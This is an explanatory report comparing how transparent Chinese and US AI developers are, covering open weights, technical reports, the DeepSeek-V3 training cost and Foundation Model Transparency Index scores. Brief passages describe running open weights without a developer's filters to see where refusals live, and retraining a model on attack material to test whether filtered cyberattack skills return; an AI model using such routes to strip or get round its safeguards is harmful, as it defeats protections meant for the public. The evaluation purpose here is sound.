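# How transparent Chinese and United States AI developers are: disclosure practice, legal duties and gaps in the evidence

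## The firms, their documents and the meanings of transparency

An AI developer's transparency is how much it discloses about how it built its large AI models, what they can do, which dangers it tested for and what it does about those dangers. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Which group is more open depends on the kind of openness being compared, because a company can release a finished model without publishing its safety tests, or publish a detailed account of its tests while keeping the model on its own servers.

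### Models and the papers that come with them

A *foundation model* is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many uses. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for instance, writes and debugs code, analyses financial documents and builds games, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. It is also Alibaba's *flagship model*, the model a developer currently presents as its most important. Flagships change every few months, so a statement about what a firm discloses needs to name the model and the date.

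Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model gives useful output. Whoever has the file of weights can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Developers and journalists often call these models "open source", a term that overstates their openness, since the training data and training code may stay secret. With other models, the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model through a website or an API, a connection through which other programs send requests. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that the difference matters for safety because a company controls how people use a model on its own service, while someone who holds the weights can run it outside those controls.

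A *technical report* is a developer's own paper on how it built a model and how the model scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on its V3 model is a typical example, and its readers are mostly engineers. DeepSeek also offers ordinary users a much more general explanation of how its models work and how it trains them.

In a *system card*, the developer describes a model's risks, the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it added, usually on the day of release. Anthropic issued one in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. The company lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A system card can describe these differences in safeguards,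 while a paper about how Anthropic trained the model would do little to distinguish the two products.

A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could escape human control. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot ran one on its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, having it look for weaknesses in software and exploit them in a controlled setting. A high score on such a test is a reason to add safeguards or hold the model back, whereas on an ordinary coding benchmark it is the result a developer hopes for. An *independent test* is one run by a body other than the developer.

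A *risk policy* is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy in the "transparency centre" of its website in December 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. The summary includes the conditions under which DeepSeek will release a model's weights.

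*Public disclosure* is information that anyone can read, such as a system card or a posted policy. A *regulatory filing* is information that a firm gives to a state authority, which may publish all, part or none of it. Chinese firms, for example, make filings under a mandatory algorithm registration system, which the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, traces to the country's internet regulator.

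### The firms

Alibaba and DeepSeek are both based in Hangzhou but have little else in common as companies. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud group listed in New York and Hong Kong. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November 2026, is not open-weight, though Alibaba has promised to release the weights of smaller models in the series. Whether Alibaba counts as an open developer therefore depends on the model and the year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual academic study of how much developers disclose, still placed Alibaba among the developers with open flagship models, along with DeepSeek, Meta and IBM.

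DeepSeek is a privately held company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 out of the AI research unit of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had started with two classmates. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reports that he still owned 67.4% of DeepSeek in November 2026 and that the company was preparing for a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Its new shareholders include Tencent and the state-controlled telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*.

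Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and announced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in October 2026. The company is private, valued at about $50 billion, and may list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Tencent, the listed group that owns the messaging app WeChat, released its Hunyuan 4 model in late 2026. ByteDance, the private company that created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot on its own models.

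On the American side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its flagship model since November 2026 is GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company is not yet publicly traded but may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was developing AI safely, and that Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's leading models are Claude Fable 5.2, which any paying subscriber can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations must apply to use.

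Google, part of the listed group Alphabet, makes the Gemini models, most recently Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Meta, the listed owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. His rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. IBM, also listed, sells to businesses rather than consumers, and its Granite models are open-weight.

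### Four questions

Wan and colleagues call transparency "a nebulous concept". The sentence "DeepSeek is transparent", for example, is too vague to test against evidence unless the writer specifies what the company is open about, to whom, at what point in a model's life, and whether anyone outside the company can check what it says.

Wan and colleagues sort disclosures by the stage they concern. Disclosures about inputs cover the training data, the human labour behind the data, and the *training compute* (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP). Others cover the model's properties, abilities and risks. The rest cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how it affects the economy. A firm may disclose a lot about one stage and little about another. Alibaba has said that Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active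 for each token (a word or piece of a word). It also reportedly filtered parts of the training data to remove offensive cyberattack capabilities, but neither disclosure describes the data that remained.

It also matters whether a firm discloses only that it did something or also what the results were. According to a Mint comparison of Chinese and American safety measures, DeepSeek says that throughout development it carries out safety assessments and red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. This statement describes DeepSeek's procedures but gives no results.

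AI developers may disclose information to the public, a regulator, a tester under contract, or investors. When Anthropic sold its shares, it had to write a prospectus for investors, which anyone can read. In it, Anthropic reported its revenue for the first half of 2026 and warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. A privately held company has no shares on an exchange and so does not have to write a prospectus, which is why ownership matters to transparency. Some facts about private companies are still public, such as Liang's share in DeepSeek, which appears in Chinese company registry filings. A tester under contract may get to use a model that the public has not seen, under terms that limit what the tester can publish.

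Whether testing and disclosure come before or after release matters more when a model's weights are open, because the developer cannot recall the files. If a worrying test result appears a month after release, a developer that runs the model only on its own servers can tighten the filters or switch the model off. If a hundred thousand people have downloaded the model, the result is still useful, but the developer can no longer do either for their copies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic let outside evaluators test Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, including the British government's AI Security Institute and METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. System cards usually come out at release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro for 24 October and promised the weights for 4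 November, a schedule that left eleven days in which outsiders could read the company's claims but not examine the weights.

Alibaba produced the coding scores it announced for Qwen4-Max, and Mint notes that nobody has independently verified them. OpenAI likewise assigned GPT-6.2 Astra's risk ratings itself. Both companies may be right, but outsiders have to take their word for it.

Open weights partly help outsiders check a developer's claims. An outside laboratory can rerun a benchmark and examine the model without the filters that the developer puts around its own service. Exame reports that DeepSeek plans to test without these filters when it is considering a model for download, because a copy run elsewhere does not necessarily include them. But the weights contain no list of the training data and no record of which tests the developer ran. An open release can therefore make it easy to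 check a claim that the model solves a certain class of problem, without making it any easier to check a claim that the company tested the model for biological risks in the spring.

### A firm that releases weights and publishes no tests

Whether an AI developer counts as transparent depends on what kind of disclosure the term covers. A firm could, for example, release the weights of its flagship model and file a safety assessment with its government, but publish no test results.

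A firm that releases a model's weights is very transparent about the finished model. Everyone can get the weights on the day of release, and a laboratory with enough hardware can check most claims about what the model does. The hardware requirement can be substantial, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. A reader can learn much less from the weights about how the firm made the model, and would need a technical report for that.

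The firm discloses its safety assessment only to the government. Officials may know in detail what the firm tested, possibly before release, and may be able to ask for more. The public knows at most that the firm filed an assessment, and cannot tell how long it is or whether it covers biological weapons or only offensive language.

Finally, the firm tells the public nothing about test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ran tests and withheld the results or ran none. Anyone can download the model and test it, which is the best argument for counting open weights as a form of safety disclosure. But these outside tests start after release and can establish only what the model is able to do. They cannot establish what the firm knew when it decided to release the model, which one needs to know to judge the firm.

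In September 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of "frontier risks", the severe dangers that the most capable models might pose. DeepSeek had already released the weights of its main models, but the scope and date of the evaluation were not made public, and attempts to get a comment from the company failed. The evidence is weak because it is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources. It gives some reason to think that an evaluation took place, but no reason to think that it was either thorough or careless.

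### Who wants to know

Users have the most direct interest in transparency. Companies and researchers outside China download Chinese open-weight models, adapt them and run them on their own machines. A company that does this takes over part of the developer's role, often without the developer's filters, so it has reason to ask how the model behaved in tests without those filters.

Governments want the information because they have to decide what to permit. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by early 2025 Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked or banned DeepSeek's app on government devices, and NASA and the US Navy had told their staff not to use DeepSeek. The four governments objected to how the app manages data, an objection that applies to the hosted service. A ministry that ran the downloaded weights on its own server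 would not have to send any data to Hangzhou. To decide whether to run them, it would instead need to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

Chinese and US developers also watch each other and use what they see. In proposals sent to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and used this to argue for restrictions on Chinese models. According to IT之家, DeepSeek's risk policy sets stricter conditions for releasing a model's weights once the model matches the strongest open-weight model, and stricter conditions again once it reaches the global frontier. To apply this rule, DeepSeek has to know how capable its competitors' models are, and it relies partly on what those competitors choose to publish.

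## What open weights and technical reports reveal, and what they leave out

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max illustrates how much outsiders can learn from a model's weights. Alibaba began offering the model on its own service on 2 August 2026. Ten days later it released the weights as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, along with a page of documentation called a model card.

### What an outsider can learn from the files

The download contains the weights and configuration files. The configuration sets out the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, Qwen3.8-Max has 92 layers and 2.4 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts. For each token, the model picks ten of its 512 experts and adds a shared one that it always uses, so it uses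 only 95 billion parameters, about 4% of the total. Anyone who downloads the model can check these figures, because the files would not load properly if the figures were wrong.

The files take up about 4.8 terabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. NVIDIA, the US company that makes most of the chips used in AI, says that running the model requires data-centre-scale hardware. Smaller releases are much easier to handle. Willison, a programmer who reviews AI models on his blog, tried a compressed copy of the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a desktop machine.

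When NVIDIA (2026) published a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Max in August, it also tested the uncompressed weights for comparison. Four of the benchmarks it used also appear on Alibaba's model card.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Alibaba's score for Qwen3.8-Max | NVIDIA's score for the released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 92.6 | 92.55 |
| HLE | Expert questions from many subjects | 43.6 | 41.43 |
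| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 82.8 | 79.93 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Multi-step work on a computer's command line | 86.6 | 76.03 |

The science scores are almost identical, but the command-line scores differ by more than ten points. Differences in the test setup or in the model tested could each explain some of that gap, so it does not show that Alibaba inflated its result. In command-line tasks, a model works through a harness, the software that passes its commands to the computer and returns the output. Alibaba used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as the harness, allowed five hours per task and averaged ten runs. NVIDIA's card lists a token limit but no harness. Alibaba also lists its scores under the name of the hosted model, which has features that the released weights lack. Because downloaded weights do not change, a second laboratory can test exactly the model that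 the first one tested. Customers could also rerun the benchmarks through Alibaba's API, but Alibaba can change the hosted model at any time.

The weights are less useful for checking results on benchmarks that Alibaba wrote itself. Its model card marks at least five as in-house, including one for software engineering and one for office work. An outsider with the weights cannot repeat these tests unless Alibaba publishes the tasks.

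An outsider can also run the weights without the developer's filters to find out whether a safeguard is built into the model or the hosted service. If the model still refuses a dangerous request, the developer trained it to refuse. If it complies but the hosted chatbot refuses, the safeguard is in the service, and anyone who runs the weights elsewhere won't have it.

Finally, open weights let outsiders train a model further and see how it changes. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) adapts the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's earlier Qwen3 model to industrial 3D printing. The same technique could test a safety claim, such as Alibaba's claim that it filtered cyberattack data out of Qwen4-Max's training. Alibaba kept the data on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026).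 The test would be to train the model on a small amount of attack material and measure how quickly it learns the missing skill. If a few hours of training were enough, the filtering would be a weak safeguard for an open release. But Qwen4-Max is closed, so outsiders can't run this test unless Alibaba gives them access.

### What the files do not contain

The weights do not include a list of the training texts, but researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage word for word, which is good evidence that the passage was in the training data. If the model fails to reproduce it, that proves very little, because models do not retain the exact wording of most of their training text.

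Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.8-Max gives no token count, data sources or training hardware, and its entry for the training stage reads "Pre-training & Post-training". NVIDIA's card for its compressed version of the model uses a form with fields for the type of training data and how the developer collected and labelled it. All of these fields read "Undisclosed". On the same form, NVIDIA names the dataset it used to calibrate the compression.

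The weights also do not reveal what the model cost to develop, because a developer that succeeded at the first attempt and one that discarded twenty failed attempts could end up with identical files. The compute used in the final training run is easier to estimate, since it is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. An outsider can get the parameter count from the files but needs the developer to supply the token count.

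The model files include no record of safety tests and are a poor guide to the hosted service. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max accepts only text and always reasons at length before it answers. The version on Alibaba's servers, which most customers use, also accepts images, can answer without the reasoning step and comes with built-in tools. Testing the downloaded model therefore can't show whether the hosted version would misuse an image.

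### What the technical reports add

Technical reports can supply some of what is missing from the weights, and DeepSeek's are among the most detailed from any large developer. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, a type that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. In the main stage, pre-training, the model learned to predict text. DeepSeek then extended the length of text the model can handle to 32,000 tokens, and later to 128,000. In post-training, the model learned from example answers and then from rewards for good ones. The report also describes how DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which saves memory and time. DeepSeek says nobody had previously shown that this method works on a model of this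 size.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the next generation, covers two models. DeepSeek trained the larger, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), on 33 trillion tokens, and the smaller, which has 284 billion parameters (13 billion active), on 32 trillion. DeepSeek gives the training settings in enough detail for another laboratory to copy many of them, including the learning rate (how far each step of training adjusts the weights) and the number of tokens per step. It has also released some of the code, including a program that speeds up communication between chips.

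The V4 report includes unflattering details that a firm interested only in publicity would leave out. DeepSeek writes that training was unstable, with sudden jumps in the model's error that recurred even after it went back to an earlier state. Two techniques solved the problem, but DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why they work. It estimates that its best model trails the global frontier by about three to six months on reasoning tasks. It also reports that the larger V4 model, before post-training, scores 59.2 on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, below its predecessor's 63.9. These disclosures are a reason to trust DeepSeek's account of its engineering, but a weaker reason to trust it on subjects where candour would do it more harm.

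The account of V4's training data is much less detailed. DeepSeek started from the data for V3 and added to it. The section on data construction lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers and technical reports. It also describes a larger multilingual collection and says that DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced, machine-generated web pages. But it names no website, book collection or licensed archive, so readers cannot tell from it whether DeepSeek used a particular newspaper, or personal data from a particular forum.

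In the V4 report, DeepSeek writes that it validated its method for spreading experts across chips on both NVIDIA processors and Ascend processors from the Chinese company Huawei, with speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary use. This shows that part of DeepSeek's software works on Chinese chips, but it does not establish which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which someone studying the effect of US export controls would want to know.

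Alibaba documented Qwen3, released in April 2025, in a similar way. The Decoder's *Qwen3 series from Alibaba debuts with benchmark results matching top competitors* (2025) reports that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, drawn from web content, documents and specially generated mathematics and programming data. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* describes the training stages, which began with general knowledge in 119 languages, moved on to science and code to improve reasoning, and finished with long texts.

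Alibaba has disclosed less about the models that followed. On the page listing its open releases, Qwen writes that it trained Qwen3.5 on "trillions of multimodal tokens" and, during post-training, in "million-agent environments". The first phrase fits almost any quantity a large developer would use. The team asks researchers to cite blog posts for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, instead of the technical reports that would normally be expected. So Alibaba released the weights of its best model in August 2026 but disclosed less about how it was trained than it had for its models a year earlier.

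In the United States, Meta has published comparable figures for its open-weight models. The Decoder gives 22 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally kept the parameter and token counts of their closed flagships secret. Alibaba's benchmark table for Qwen3.8-Max compares it with two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI, but readers can relate only Alibaba's scores to a known model size. Whether a firm releases weights seems to affect this kind of disclosure more than which country it is in. There are exceptions, such as Alibaba stating the size of the closed Qwen4-Max, but readers have to take the company's word for the size of a closed model.

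### The $5.6 million training run

The best-known figure in any of these documents is the cost of training DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek calculated it by counting the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) and multiplying them by $2, an assumed hourly rental price for an H800 chip.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
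| Extending the text length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are consistent with the rest of its paper. It states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000. Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 54 days of pre-training, which agrees with the paper's "less than two months". A false figure could also be consistent in this way, so an outside check is stronger evidence. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for how much arithmetic a model of a given size needs, and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour, a little under $1.20.

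The dollar figure depends heavily on the assumed price. The same run would cost $2.8 million at $1 per GPU-hour and $11.2 million at $4. GPU-hours are therefore the better number to quote.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares those hours with the 30.84 million that Meta needed, on the superior H100 chip, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. Meta used about eleven times as many hours. Its model is not a mixture of experts, so it uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, which is also a ratio of about eleven. If the two companies trained on similar amounts of text, the difference in architecture would explain most of the gap in hours. The paper also mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The doubts are understandable, but the reported hours agree with the formulas, so the final run is unlikely to have taken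 several times that many.

DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs of architectures, algorithms and data. Because the total is GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price, it also omits salaries and data collection. The post-training figure is especially easy to misread. DeepSeek puts it at 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, but at this stage V3 learned to reason partly from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. The paper's table does not appear to include the cost of training that model.

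The $5.6 million figure is a believable price for repeating the final training run, for someone who already knows exactly what to do. It leaves out what DeepSeek spent to get to that point. Any estimate of that spending depends mostly on guesses about how many chips the company owns, what it paid for them and how many experiments it ran. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "Money has never been the problem for us". He named the bans on advanced chips as the real obstacle.

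The figure also does not apply to later models. Using the rule that compute grows with active parameters times tokens, pre-training the larger V4 model took about three times as much compute as pre-training V3, excluding the extra compute needed for very long texts.

### Whose answers did the model learn from?

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). DeepSeek openly describes its own use of the technique. It distilled reasoning skills from an R1-series model into V3. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

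US developers have accused Chinese developers of training models on the outputs of American ones without permission. The sources of training data are the least documented part of the record, and examining a model's weights does not settle where its data came from. If a Chinese model phrases its answers like ChatGPT, or even claims to be ChatGPT, its developer may have deliberately collected millions of ChatGPT's answers. But a model trained on ordinary web pages will also pick up some of ChatGPT's habits, because the web is full of text that people generated with ChatGPT and posted.

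DeepSeek's remarks on data also do not settle whether it deliberately collected machine-written text from a competitor's service. The company writes that it filtered automatically generated and templated pages out of V4's web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on the output of other models. DeepSeek therefore knew that its sources contained machine-written text, but a company could reasonably filter such text out of its web data and still collect it from a competitor.

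Outsiders normally cannot see the records that would give better evidence of distillation. The American companies have logs of which accounts sent which questions, and how many. The Chinese companies know what went into their training sets. If an accuser publishes only totals from its logs, readers have to take its word, as they do when a developer publishes only the categories of its data. It is reasonable to think that distillation took place, but outsiders may still be unable to say how much of any particular model's ability came from it.

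American developers have also failed to fully disclose the origins of their products. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, recounts that Cursor, a US coding company, revealed in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. People had speculated about this for some time. The case differs from the accusation against the Chinese firms because Moonshot had released the weights for others to build on. But until Cursor disclosed this, its customers could not be sure where part of the model they were paying for came from.

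### Alibaba withholds its flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, three months after it had released those of Qwen3.8-Max. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba had until then kept every model in its Max line closed since the line began in January 2025, and had released weights only for smaller models. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates the start of the closures later, to September 2025, with Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba Cloud described as having over a trillion parameters and offered through its API and chat service. In both accounts, Qwen3.8-Max was an exception to Alibaba's usual practice, and the company returned to that practice with Qwen4-Max.

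Alibaba's explanation for the decision is hard to find. The Straits Times reported the decision in November without giving a reason from the company. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Alibaba reaffirmed its open-source strategy by pointing to the smaller Qwen4 models. The closest thing to a rationale dates from the spring, after Alibaba had released three closed models within three days. Jordamøn reports that the company then promised to keep offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and to reserve the most capable ones for paid access. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that small models on users' devices and large models in the cloud complement each other, because developers who start with small models end up needing computing power for large ones.

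Outside observers mostly agree with that commercial argument. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, argues that Chinese developers need revenue and have far less investment money than their American competitors, and that customers have less reason to pay for access to the best model if they can download it for free. It notes that Z.ai had also announced a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo. Alibaba has a particular reason to want paying customers, since it has set itself a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years.

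A commercial motive explains more of Alibaba's decisions to withhold the Max models' weights than a safety motive does, because the earlier Max models were closed before the incidents that raised concern about what attackers could do with open-weight models. Safety may also have played a part with Qwen4-Max. Alibaba strengthened that model's safeguards as the concern was growing, and withholding the weights keeps the filters in force. But the launch coverage doesn't attribute this reasoning to Alibaba, so the decision can't be taken as evidence of how the company weighs risks.

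The need for revenue does not explain every release decision, because Alibaba also needed revenue in August, when it gave away Qwen3.8-Max. The most likely explanation is competition. While Alibaba kept its best models to itself, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns making the strongest open-weight model, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max only days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Thorbecke argued in April that giving up open models could cost Chinese firms more than it saved, since free weights attract developers around the world and put pressure on American companies' prices. If this is right, Alibaba may open a flagship again when a competitor's release makes it worthwhile.

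In the meantime, outsiders have one indirect way to study the closed model. Qwen described Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open-weight model that Willison ran on his desktop, as an early preview of the architecture in Qwen4. Researchers can examine it to see how the new design works.

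## How transparency scorecards rate Chinese and United States firms

Several groups have built scorecards that combine many kinds of disclosure into one result. The most detailed is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Its third edition, announced in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), was the first to include Chinese companies. DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 40.69 for all 13 companies.

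### How the index works

Wan and colleagues wrote 100 indicators, each worth one point if a company has disclosed a particular fact and none if it hasn't. A company's score is the sum of its points. Of the indicators, 34 cover inputs, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover what happens once people use it. The requirements are fairly exact. For example, to earn the point for the languages in its training data, a company has to list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data and give its share.

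On some items, a company can earn a point without disclosing the information if it explains why it can't. A developer that rents its computers can score on energy use by stating which figures its supplier has not given it. A developer whose contract forbids it to reveal what it pays for licensed data can score by saying so. DeepSeek owns its cluster, so the energy exception is of little use to it.

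In April 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report on their own flagship model, down from 14 a year earlier. The team then chose six more companies for their importance, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and wrote their reports itself. Of the three other Chinese developers it had approached, Baidu and 01.AI declined, and Zhipu, now Z.ai, did not respond. The index has no scores for Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent or ByteDance.

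For the six reports it wrote, the team searched company websites, model cards, papers, code repositories and documents that the companies had submitted to regulators. A Chinese-speaking member did an extra round of searches on Alibaba and DeepSeek. The team also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, search the same kinds of sources. Two people then independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion.

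Every company received its draft scores and could reply. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 items, and their totals rose by 9.71 points. Wan and colleagues name only two of the six firms that had not written a report, DeepSeek and Anthropic, as participants in this round.

The agreement rate shows that two people who read the same evidence usually reached the same verdict, but not whether they had all the evidence. In the comparison with the AI agent, the human team found more on 16 of Alibaba's indicators, and the agent found more on another 16. If each search missed that much, the two together probably missed something as well, and Alibaba apparently did not use its chance to point it out. Its score of 26 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. An average gain in the reply round would have raised it to about 36, above DeepSeek.

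### The scores

| Company | Headquarters | Model scored | Open weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company | 95 |
| Writer | United States | Palmyra X5 | No | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba-1.6 | Yes | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 4 | No | Index team | 46 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 2.5 | No | Company | 41 |
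| Amazon | United States | Nova Premier | No | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | United States | o3 | No | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | United States | Llama 4 | Yes | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | Yes | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | No | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | United States | Midjourney V7 | No | Index team | 14 |
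| xAI | United States | Grok 3 | No | Index team | 14 |

Open-weight developers average 50.0 and the others 34.9 (calculated from the totals), but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, average about 30. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two Chinese firms, scored poorly despite releasing their weights. Releasing the weights directly earns only one point, the same as stating how much water the training run used. Readers who value a downloadable model more than a water figure will think the totals underrate DeepSeek and Alibaba.

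The companies also did well and badly on very different topics, which the totals do not show. The next table gives the share of available points that six of them earned on some of the main topics.

| Topic (number of indicators) | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the firm acquired its data (12) | 17% | 17% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% |
| Compute (9) | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% |
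| Model information (4) | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Risks (5) | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 0% | 0% | 57% | 71% | 43% | 29% |

DeepSeek discloses far more than OpenAI or Anthropic about the computing behind its model, and both Chinese firms disclose more about their models' design. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more than the Chinese firms about risks and safeguards. They are two of only four companies, out of 13, that tested for risks before release and published the results at release. DeepSeek earned one point on risks, for listing the risks it had considered. Google and Meta also earned only one, so the risk scores don't divide cleanly by country.

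The indicators for monitoring after release cover whether a developer pays outsiders who find flaws, promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith, and reports security incidents and misuse. Neither Chinese firm earned any of the seven points on this topic. The percentages are coarse, since some topics have only four or five indicators and a single point can move a company by 20 or 25 percentage points, but a score of zero out of seven is less likely to be an accident of the scoring.

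Google withholds some of the facts that DeepSeek publishes. It told the team that a compute figure, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the training data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help bad actors reverse-engineer the model. DeepSeek had published the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the chip hours together.

### How DeepSeek won and lost its points

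The team published its evidence and reasons for each item in reports such as Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. That report covers R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, so the scorers used the papers on both models.

DeepSeek earned the point for data size because it had disclosed that V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and had published enough detail to estimate that R1 added about 4 billion. It earned another for training time, although the scorers added up the stages themselves to get about 2.8 million GPU-hours and 67 days. They were also generous about how DeepSeek divides its computing power internally. The indicator calls for a breakdown by team, but they gave DeepSeek the point for a breakdown by training stage.

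The scorers were stricter about training compute. DeepSeek scored zero because it published GPU-hours but no figure in FLOP, although the scorers noted that one could be estimated from the hours. A simpler estimate uses the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training V3 (this report's calculation). R1 added only about 5% to the GPU-hours. The index requires only one significant figure, which a specialist can calculate from DeepSeek's own papers. The item is scored yes or no, so OpenAI also received a zero, even though it has not published the inputs that outsiders would need to do the same calculation for o3.

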